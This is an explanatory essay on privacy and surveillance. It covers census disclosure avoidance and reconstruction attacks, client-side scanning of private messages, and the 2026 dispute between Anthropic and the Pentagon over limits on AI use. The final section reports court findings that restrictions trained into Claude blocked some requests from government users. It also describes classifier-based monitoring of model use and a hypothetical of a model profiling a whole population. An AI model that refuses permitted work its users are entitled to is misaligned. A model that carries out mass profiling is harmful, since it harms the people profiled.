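John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, replied that guesswork would do about as well. Most blocks are fairly uniform, so guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each person's block would be right 77.8 percent of the time. In the Bureau's worst case, about 76 percent of the matches were right. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes the same argument using real 2010 data, and adds that a census is supposed to make such inferences possible.

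The critics are right that the 58 percent figure is weak evidence of what the tables gave away. But guessing the most common race and ethnicity on a block always fails for people who differ from it. In the blocks that the Bureau had rebuilt exactly, Abowd found 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from their block's most common, and the attack identified theirs correctly 95 percent of the time. This group is much smaller than 180 million, but it probably has the most to fear from a hostile government. Outsiders can do some of this too. FCW's *Census Bureau data susceptible to ‘reconstruction attacks’ exposing individual data, report claims* (2023) describes University of Pennsylvania computer scientists who rebuilt individual records from census statistics with methods that work on an ordinary laptop.

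### Adding noise to a count

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any published result can depend on one person. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A method M of producing statistics is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Whatever the agency publishes would then have been almost as likely if that person's record had been different. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the two probabilities can differ. The larger can be at most 1.11 times the smaller at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 148 times at ε = 5.

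An agency can meet the definition by adding random noise to a count. It usually draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a peaked curve centred on zero. The scale is 1/ε because one person can change the count by at most 1. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 2, and the chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−t/2). The published count therefore falls within 5 of the true one about 92 percent of the time.

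In the alcohol example, the noise might be −2 for the first count and +3 for the second. The attacker would see 45 and then 49, as if leaving the woman out had raised the number of patients treated. An attacker who at first thought it equally likely that she had or hadn't been treated could end up at most 62 percent sure.

The average error at this setting is 2, which is about 4 percent of a count of 47 but 0.04 percent of a count of 4,700. Noise therefore most distorts the figures for small places and small groups, where the risk of exposing someone is also greatest.

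Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the agency drew fresh noise each time, someone who asked for the same count 400 times and averaged the answers would usually get within 0.3 of the true count. The epsilons of separate answers add up, so the agency has to set a total, called the *privacy budget*, and divide it among everything it publishes.

The Bureau had to choose the size of the privacy budget, since mathematics doesn't determine it. For the records of people in the 2020 redistricting data, it chose 17.14, using a variant of the definition. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the formal guarantee was weak. The better evidence for the 2020 method is Abowd's practical finding that it defended against reconstruction-based attacks.

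### The quarrel over accuracy

The Bureau announced in December 2018 that it would use differential privacy in the 2020 census. In April 2026 Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a policy group founded by Trump's budget director Russ Vought, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction", Columbia Gorge News reports. Some right-wing influencers falsely claimed that the method had shifted political power to the Democrats by adding people to their states. Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) explains that the Bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress.

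It did add noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts. Osborne has a point about single blocks, whose published figures may be wrong, but the errors largely cancel out in a congressional district made up of thousands of blocks. A small town or a tribe that plans its services from local counts has a better complaint than a party drawing congressional maps.

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on 4 June, bans noise in anything the Census Bureau publishes. The Bureau must instead prefer *coarsening* (giving less detail, for example by rounding or combining areas) and may use *suppression* (withholding figures) only as a last resort. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers swapping records between places, so the Bureau can't return to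 the protection it used in 2010.

Unlike a noisy figure, a coarse one can be exactly true, and anyone can see what it leaves out. A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate" noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but didn't respond to a request for examples. Coarsening also removes detail. Abowd expects most mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable, and Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) warns that the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data or both.

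Privacy could suffer because coarsening and suppression don't rule out working out hidden figures by subtracting published ones. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, says in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* that people can often undo both methods. An agency can prevent this by publishing little enough. Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between detail and confidentiality, and the arithmetic supports this.

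The Bureau plans to publish sample data for comment in mid-2027 and to test the final design for 2030 in a 2028 rehearsal. A new president could revoke the order in 2029, but most of the preparation would be over by then. The ban has already disrupted the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of topics such as income and commuting. Its first 2025 results came out six weeks late, and in late November the next release still had no date, according to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*.

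Some critics also want the 2020 census results republished. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026) cites a strategy document from Vought on republishing that census without differential privacy and without noncitizens. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued to force the release of new 2020 data and refiled in February 2026 after judges ruled that it had sued too late, 404 Media reports. Publishing exact tables would remove the noise from answers people gave six years ago, and the Bureau couldn't take the tables back once they were released.

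### Block counts of Japanese Americans

Differencing and reconstruction expose individuals, but a table can also do harm without identifying anyone. The Census Bureau published its first figures on people of Japanese ancestry, drawn from the 1940 census, two days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. In January 1942 it gave counts for census tracts, areas of a few thousand people, to the military. Seltzer and Anderson found that it also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each block, and sent a senior statistician, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with their removal. The government held about 120,000 people in camps.

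Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, points out in LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make Japanese American Internment Possible* that the figures revealed nobody's identity. But the army learned from them which blocks to go to. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* states that special tabulations of the census cards became the basis of the evacuation plan. In 2000, Prewitt publicly apologised for the Bureau's role.

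The 1929 law then in force barred the Bureau from publishing anything that identified an individual. It also prohibited using census information "to the detriment of the person or persons" it concerned. The block maps arguably complied with the first rule but plainly broke the second.

Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, use the term *mesodata* for totals covering areas small enough that someone can use them to find and target a vulnerable group. Mesodata fall between *microdata*, which are individual records, and *macrodata*, which are totals for a country or other large area. Confidentiality laws usually protect only microdata. In 2003 the Census Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code. The department said it wanted the counts to decide which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer consider absurd.

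Differential privacy would not have protected Japanese Americans in 1942. If 40 of them lived on a block, noise at ε = 0.5 would usually give a figure between 35 and 45, and soldiers would have gone to the same block. Differential privacy limits what a result reveals about one person, but the limit loosens as the group grows. Adding or removing 40 people can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(40 × 0.5), or about 485 million. Coarsening, the Commerce Department's preferred method, offers protection here that noise can't, because a county total would not have identified any street.

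That holds only if the agency also refuses to make finer tables for other parts of the government. Whoever checks the outputs of a system like OpenSAFELY also has to decide whether to refuse such detail. A map of patients by ethnicity and street might lead someone to a minority's homes even if it identifies no patient.

### Who can open the records

Because the Bureau keeps the individual records, it can produce another table, or a list of names if the law changes. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed giving investigators access to individual census records. The Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, opposed the bill, and its sponsors dropped it, partly because it would have discouraged people from answering the 1940 census. The administration forced Austin to retire in early 1941. His successor, J. C. Capt, lobbied for access within days of taking the job, and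 Congress granted access in March 1942 in the Second War Powers Act.

In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington while investigating threats to the president, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). The Census Bureau supplied names and locations. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* notes that the records don't show the Bureau doing the same elsewhere in the country. The 1942 wartime provision that allowed such disclosures lapsed in 1947. Today an employee who discloses census answers faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, but Congress could change the law again.

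The surest protection is not to collect the data, as the Netherlands eventually decided about religion in its population register. In September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. A leaked draft of the final rule, described in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes*, cites the internment and the 2003 figures on Arab Americans as evidence that a government may use such data against a minority.

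The history supports that argument, but minorities have reasons to want the data. Seltzer and Anderson noted in 2001 that advocates for some vulnerable groups were among the strongest supporters of detailed questions, because the answers help prove and correct discrimination. Civil rights groups now say they would struggle to challenge unfair voting districts without the census figures. The Bureau replies that other surveys can still ask about race, but those surveys cover only a sample of the population and depend on the census for accurate estimates.

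The Bureau also proposes to count only citizens, US nationals and permanent residents, so it would have to establish each person's immigration status. The draft also ties a person's usual residence to their tax records. The census would then hold less information about race but more about immigration status, which is more useful to an agency looking for people to deport. In a November 2026 poll, 43 percent of California voters had little or no confidence that their census answers would stay private, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A quarter of California voters unsure they will respond to the next* (2026). If people stay out of the count because they fear how the government will use it, the results will be inaccurate no matter how the Bureau publishes them.

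## Scanning private messages: one mechanism for both uses

A messaging service with end-to-end encryption can't read the messages it delivers, because only the sender's and the recipient's devices hold the keys. If a government asks what people wrote, the company can't tell it. The company also can't search the messages for photographs of child sexual abuse, though many services run this search on unencrypted files on their servers. *Client-side scanning* would move the search to the user's phone, where software can check a picture before the phone encrypts it.

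Apple published the first concrete design in August 2021. It covered photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, the company's online storage, but a messaging app could check pictures in much the same way.

### How Apple's scanner would have worked

Apple (2021) described the process in a review of the system's security:

1. Child protection organisations that may legally hold abuse images turn each known image into a *perceptual hash*. This is a short fingerprint that should stay the same if someone resizes, crops or re-encodes the picture.
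2. Apple keeps only the fingerprints that at least two organisations under different governments have supplied. It encrypts this list and builds it into the operating system, which is the same for every user in the world.
3. When a user uploads a photo to iCloud Photos, the phone compares the photo's fingerprint with the list. The encryption prevents the phone from learning the result. The phone sends the result to Apple in a sealed "safety voucher", along with a low-resolution copy of the photo.
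4. Apple's servers can open an account's vouchers only after it passes a threshold, initially 30 matches, and then only the vouchers that match. Before that they can't even count the matches, because phones mix in dummy vouchers.
5. A second fingerprint method checks the opened pictures, and then an Apple employee looks at them. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse, which works with the police.

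The threshold protects people from errors. When Apple tested 100 million ordinary photos, three matched by mistake. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and chose a threshold that would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion. At that rate, someone with 5 million photos would have about five false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be roughly 3 in 100 trillion. This assumes that errors are independent, but errors in a burst of nearly identical photos might not be. If a single match were enough to flag an account, someone with only 10,000 photos would have about a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged.

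### The case for scanning

Reports of online child sexual abuse rose from 1 million in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*. The 2025 reports contained 61.8 million files. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) argues that online platforms let offenders commit existing kinds of abuse on a larger scale and make new kinds possible. If a service that now checks its users' files adopts end-to-end encryption, many of its reports will stop even though the abuse continues.

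Apple's design would also have revealed less than ordinary scanning. A company that scans files on its own servers can read all of them, whereas Apple would have learned nothing about photos that didn't match. The Markup reports that NCMEC called the plan "a game changer".

Matching finds only part of the abuse. Integrity Institute's *Integrity Case Study* describes how Google's child safety team realised that most of the images it was catching had circulated for years, while previously unseen images showed many children who were still being abused. Apple's system would have ignored videos, which made up 26.3 million of the files in the 2025 reports. It would also have missed an account with 20 known abuse images, because that number fell below its threshold. Child-protection advocates criticised the threshold, including in SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021), an interview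 with the computer scientist Hany Farid.

The Internet Watch Foundation, NCMEC's British counterpart, accepts that every method misses something. Its *Separating fact from fiction* compares detection tools to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes matter less when the slices are stacked. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that matching is incomplete. It is harder to say how much abuse matching prevents, because a report doesn't necessarily lead to a child being rescued. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) notes that proper statistics on what happens after a report don't exist, and calls for the authorities to publish them before extending scanning to phones.

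### Why a different list is enough

*Bugs in our Pockets* is by fourteen security researchers, including Carmela Troncoso, who helped design DP-3T. Their main objection is that a scanner built to find abuse images can also find any other picture. A fingerprint doesn't show whether a photo is illegal, so if someone adds a photo of the Tiananmen protests to the list, the software will find copies of it in the same way. In their words, "Only policy decisions prevent the scanning expanding" to other material that interests governments. They add that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that could force companies to redirect an existing scanner.

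One precedent is Green Dam, a program that China required on new computers in 2009 and advertised as a pornography filter. The program also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website a user visited could take over the computer.

Princeton researchers Kulshrestha and Mayer reached a similar conclusion after building a scanner themselves. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021) presented their system, which was practical on phones, could hide the list and did not tell users about matches. When Apple announced its own version, they wrote a Washington Post article whose headline, as quoted by Princeton CITP, said they had "concluded the tech was dangerous". They warned that a service could swap in a different database without its users knowing.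 Hiding the list and the matches keeps offenders from learning what the police can detect, but it would also keep everyone else from learning that the system's purpose had changed.

Later laboratory experiments suggest that even a list that looks legitimate could be used for other purposes. Hooda (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tampered with 5 percent of a fingerprint database and achieved a surveillance rate of more than 40 percent at chosen locations. The better a scanner was at recognising altered copies of illegal images, the more useful it became for this surveillance, which is unusually direct evidence that the capacity for abuse cannot be separated from the function. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, showed that the supplier of the fingerprint software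 could hide in it the ability to recognise one person's face.

### Whether safeguards on the list would hold

Apple had expected some of these objections. If one government secretly added a protest photo to its own organisation's list, Apple would discard the fingerprint because no other country had supplied it. If two governments did so, Apple's reviewers would see a protest instead of a child and would not report the account. Apple also planned to publish a code for each version of the list, so users could confirm they all had the same one and auditors could check where its entries came from. It promised to refuse any request to add other images.

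These protections are good against secret tampering but weaker against a government that makes its demand openly, because Apple decides whether to keep applying them. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list together. Apple had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. A government could also press Apple to lower the threshold or give the reviewers new instructions.

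A government could order a company to build a scanner, but a company without one can answer that it has no means of carrying out the search. Once the scanner is on every phone, the company loses that argument and can object only that it doesn't want to do the search.

Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, observe that hardly anyone questioned Apple's mathematical proofs. But Apple's analysis, though normal for the profession, left out much of what critics objected to, such as how far users had to trust Apple's staff. They also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for years. Apple's design used a form of encryption in which identical files produce identical encrypted copies, which could reveal who had stored known abuse images even if they were below the threshold.

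Two years after their first system, Kulshrestha and Mayer tried to make such a list easier to trust. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, offer three kinds of proof:

- **Outside groups have approved the list.** This prevents the company from quietly changing it alone, but users have to trust the groups, and a government might be able to pressure them.
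- **A particular lawful picture is not on the list.** A campaigner could check a famous protest photo this way. Nobody can check a picture they haven't thought of.
- **Users eventually learn of false matches.** The warning comes only after someone at the company may have seen the photo.

These proofs would make it much harder to repurpose the scanner secretly. A government could still require a new list by law, and Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't fully settle whether people can trust the list or the software.

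### A test for inseparable capacity

The argument about Apple's list suggests a test for other systems, which is whether the abusive use needs new engineering or only a different list, setting or order. New engineering takes time because someone has to design, pay for and install it, and other people get a chance to notice or refuse. If no new engineering is needed, whoever controls the list or the setting can begin at once.

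The answer can differ from one abuse to another. For Apple's design it would have been:

| Abusive use | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Report people who store certain protest photos | The list and the reviewers' instructions |
| Report people who have one such photo instead of 30 | The threshold as well |
| Check photos that never leave the phone | A small amount of code |
| Search the text of messages | New software |

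If a system fails the test, the builder should look for another design before concluding that its capacity for abuse can't be separated from its legitimate function. A toll system that records every car's position fails because police can simply ask for the records, but one that calculates the bill inside the car does much better. For image matching, Abelson and colleagues looked for a safe design and found none. A model trained to recognise images of abuse would not need a list of fingerprints, but its operator could use a routine update to replace it with a model trained to recognise something else.

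Some surveillance equipment is too limited to be used for broader surveillance. Abelson and colleagues mention speed cameras that detect only speeding vehicles at one location. Following drivers across a city would require different equipment. This limit doesn't protect people permanently, because governments can pay to rebuild a system. The United States rebuilt SAVE to cover most Americans about two months after the president ordered wider access.

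Facial recognition with a watchlist fails the test. The software compares measurements of each passing face with stored ones, and it works the same way whether the list contains murder suspects or union organisers. As with number plates, deleting the faces that don't match protects only people who aren't on the list. A watchlist is easier to supervise than a list of abuse images, though, because a judge can look at each entry and ask why it is there.

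Phone networks have built-in access that lets the police listen to a suspect's calls with a court order. Tapping a journalist instead of a drug dealer takes only a different phone number, so this access doesn't prevent targeted abuse either. Tapping the whole country would need more equipment, because the access points support only a limited number of taps at once. Wiretaps are also expensive, averaging $119,000 each in the United States in 2020, whereas a scanner on every phone would make it cheap to search everyone.

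Intruders can use the same access. In 2004 and 2005, someone used interception functions in Vodafone Greece's network to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Abelson and colleagues cite this as a case in which insecure wiretapping standards helped outsiders. MIT CAMS's *Stopping Online Child Porn Is a Worthy Goal* (2025) cites a more recent breach, in which attackers exploited access that telecom companies had created to share information lawfully with the authorities. A builder therefore has to consider both who is supposed to control the list or the order and who could steal that control.

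General-purpose AI models are a further inseparable case, since a model that can summarise medical papers can also summarise files on dissidents.

### What Apple and the EU decided

Apple postponed its scanner within a month of announcing it and dropped the plan in December 2022. In 2023 it explained the decision by saying, much as its critics had, that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

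The European Union is still deciding whether to require scanning. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which authorities could order a service to scan its users' messages, even encrypted ones. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, an order could last up to 24 months for child abuse images and 12 months for grooming, which means gaining a child's trust to abuse them. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to exclude encrypted messages. The member states couldn't agree among themselves, and in October 2025 Denmark, which was chairing their talks, proposed dropping compulsory scanning.

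In the meantime, companies may scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so. tportal's *'Kontrola chata'* reports that the exemption began in 2021, lapsed on 3 April 2026, returned in July and runs until 3 April 2028. The new version no longer allows companies to scan encrypted messages on the user's device, as bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* explains.

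Negotiations on permanent rules were close to their deadline in early December 2026. A sixth round had ended in late September without agreement on private chats (Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*). Parliament wants to limit surveillance to suspects and require a judge's approval, while the Commission and the member states want broader powers. By late November, the member states were apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

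Ireland, which now chairs the member states' talks, has offered to combine the two approaches. Head Topics' *Chat scanning* summarises a leaked paper of 27 November that would make voluntary scanning permanent and add compulsory orders covering individual users or specific parts of a service. Ireland also wants to remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reports that the German Bar Association has warned this could again permit scanning on people's devices. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries have asked the negotiators to reject indiscriminate scanning. The final talks are due on 8 December, and an agreement is far from certain.

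### What a builder can still do

If no design passes the test, the builder can try to make abuse harder or more visible, or can decline the work.

Parliament's position would **narrow the purpose** of scanning by limiting searches to suspects. If the same rule applied to on-device scanning, and the software went only onto phones named in a court order, nobody could use it to search other people's phones. Abelson and colleagues consider this more consistent with human rights law than scanning every device. But the police would need a suspect first, and automatic matching is one of the ways they find suspects. The rule would also protect people much less if every phone came with a scanner that stayed off until an order arrived.

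**Splitting control between institutions.** A scanner could require several organisations to approve each new entry on its list, just as banks require more than one officer to approve important transactions so that a single dishonest employee can't do much damage. This would protect the scanner from bribery, hacking and pressure by one government, but it would fail if anyone could bypass the other organisations. Whoever controls the scanner's updates could do so by sending out a doctored version of the software, which is how French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a chat service used by drug dealers.

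Requiring a company to publish every change to the list, the threshold or the instructions lets courts, journalists and customers object before abuse becomes routine. An official who expects publicity may also never ask for an improper change. But publicity restrains only a government that has something to fear from it, and the German occupiers of the Netherlands did not. Even when the public learns that a list of abuse images has changed, it can't look at the images to check the change.

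**An end date** stops the power unless someone acts to renew it. After the EU's exemption lapsed, the member states accepted the protection for encrypted messages that they had previously resisted. But a useful power can also disappear because legislators fail to agree, as this one did for more than three months. Punto Informatico reported that large companies would go on scanning anyway, in breach of EU law. A date in a statute doesn't switch off software, so the builder should also make the scanner stop working on that date, though the operator could still release a new version.

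**Declining to build a scanner** leaves nothing for a later government to redirect, and a company that refuses can still act against abuse. ISD's *Online Safety Regulation and Private Online Communications State of Play* (2025) notes that less invasive techniques are already in wide use. One is message franking, which lets someone report an encrypted message and prove who sent it. Another is the analysis of metadata, such as who contacts whom, though stored metadata can be abused in much the same way as the NSA's telephone records.

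The best argument against declining is that these methods can't replace matching. Two people who exchange abuse images won't report each other, and their metadata may look ordinary. Some offenders whom a scanner would have caught will therefore go undetected, and an unelected company or engineer will have made that choice. The government may also hire someone else, who might build a scanner without Apple's safeguards.

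That last possibility is less of a reason to build an on-device scanner than to build most other software, because very few companies control the operating systems on the world's phones. If they refuse, a government has to pass a law to compel them, and the public can then debate it before the scanner exists. The case for refusing is weaker for wiretapping equipment, because a builder can limit the number of simultaneous taps and a judge can consider each one. A scanner installed on every phone searches people who aren't suspected of anything, and changing what it searches for only takes a new list.

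## AI models under military contract: limiting a general-purpose tool

Anyone who wanted to use Apple's scanner against protesters would first have to change its list. A general-purpose language model has no such list, because its user decides with each request what it works on. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over whether a contract should rule out some uses of its model. Anthropic's rival OpenAI accepted the department's main demand and says it enforces its own limits partly through software.

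### One ability, two uses

Suppose an intelligence analyst has 10,000 documents seized from a foreign arms smuggler. A model can extract the names, places and dates, work out which entries refer to the same person, put the events in order and summarise what each person did. If the analyst instead gives it phone locations and browsing records from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, the same steps produce a profile of everyone in the records. No builder can remove the model's ability to profile these people and keep its ability to analyse the smuggler's documents, so the model fails the test of separability.

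American agencies can buy commercial data about people without a warrant. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations as examples. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has a side in the dispute, but Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* also reports that federal law puts few limits on what the government may do with commercial data.

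Until recently, the labor needed to profile someone protected most people. If an analyst needs a day to profile one person, 1,000 analysts working 250 days a year can profile 250,000 people, fewer than one American in 1,000. If an AI model needs a minute per person, 10,000 copies could profile all 340 million Americans in about 24 days. These speeds are hypothetical, but the effect is similar to that of bulk upload in SAVE, which also removed a practical limit that no law had set.

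### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that the Pentagon began using a version called Claude Gov in March 2025. Its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

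That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic had a different reason for each exclusion. It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, and offered to help improve them. It objected to mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, the Pentagon refused Anthropic's request for a clause against collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing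 and financial data bought from brokers.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would either label it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

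Amodei rejected the Pentagon's last draft, which Anthropic said had made "virtually no progress" on either exclusion (Fortune, 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal" (WFMD). He called the demand to use the model for all lawful purposes "a simple, common-sense request" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Two designations, two rulings

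On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A day after Hegseth signed, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, who had also written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

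Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin found no reason to expect sabotage and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

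The second law covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one such incident, in 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

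National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority counted this training as manipulation, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

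Article 25 requires controllers in Europe to build protective limits into their systems, but in the United States, the ruling may now let the Pentagon treat a limit trained into a model as a reason to exclude its supplier. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That may be an exaggeration, since the Pentagon must also find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the judges accepted the Pentagon's findings on both points.

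Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

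Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports on the plan for classified work. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two exclusions in Lin's account.

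### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, which allow use for "all lawful purposes". The company says the deal also upholds three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. After criticism, the two sides added wording on surveillance on 2 March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

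| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those in the usage policy, which excludes mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons |
| Who runs the model | The Pentagon or its contractors | OpenAI supplies it only through the cloud |
| Monitoring | Software scores prompts for risk but can't block them, and Anthropic can't see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses |
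| What the supplier sees | No prompts | Security-cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop" |

Anthropic had stricter wording than OpenAI, but Lin found that it had no technical means of enforcing it. Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see what anyone asked it. The model's training still influenced what it would do, but the usage policy was only a contractual promise. OpenAI accepted looser wording and, by its own account, kept much more control. The Pentagon had at first justified excluding Anthropic partly on the grounds that a supplier might interfere with a model during an operation. Under its arrangement, OpenAI appears to have more power to do that than Anthropic had.

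The cloud-only rule limits weapons more than surveillance. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement doesn't provide. A drone with a reliable radio link might be able to use a model in the cloud instead, but the rule is still an obstacle to autonomous weapons. It doesn't hinder profiling a population, because an agency would do that work in a data centre anyway.

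OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons laws even if they change. The published clauses support this claim better for weapons than for surveillance, because they cite a Pentagon weapons directive dated 25 January 2023. For intelligence work, they name several laws and refer to "applicable" directives without excluding later versions. The full contract may be clearer.

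### Whether analysing bought data counts as surveillance

The first version of OpenAI's contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but did not cover information that was public or for sale. The amendment says the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

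The amendment fills the most obvious gap, but several uses remain doubtful:

| Use of the model | Does the amended wording forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Following a named American journalist with purchased phone locations | Yes |
| Profiling every phone near a US base to find foreign spies, when most of the phones belong to Americans | Unclear, because the Pentagon could say that it didn't intend to monitor the Americans |
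| Tracking what named Americans post publicly about the army | Probably, though the wording mentions only data that someone has bought |
| Searching purchased locations that carry no names | Only if the Pentagon accepts that the data are "identifiable" |
| Any of these at the NSA | The agreement doesn't cover the NSA, which would need a new one |

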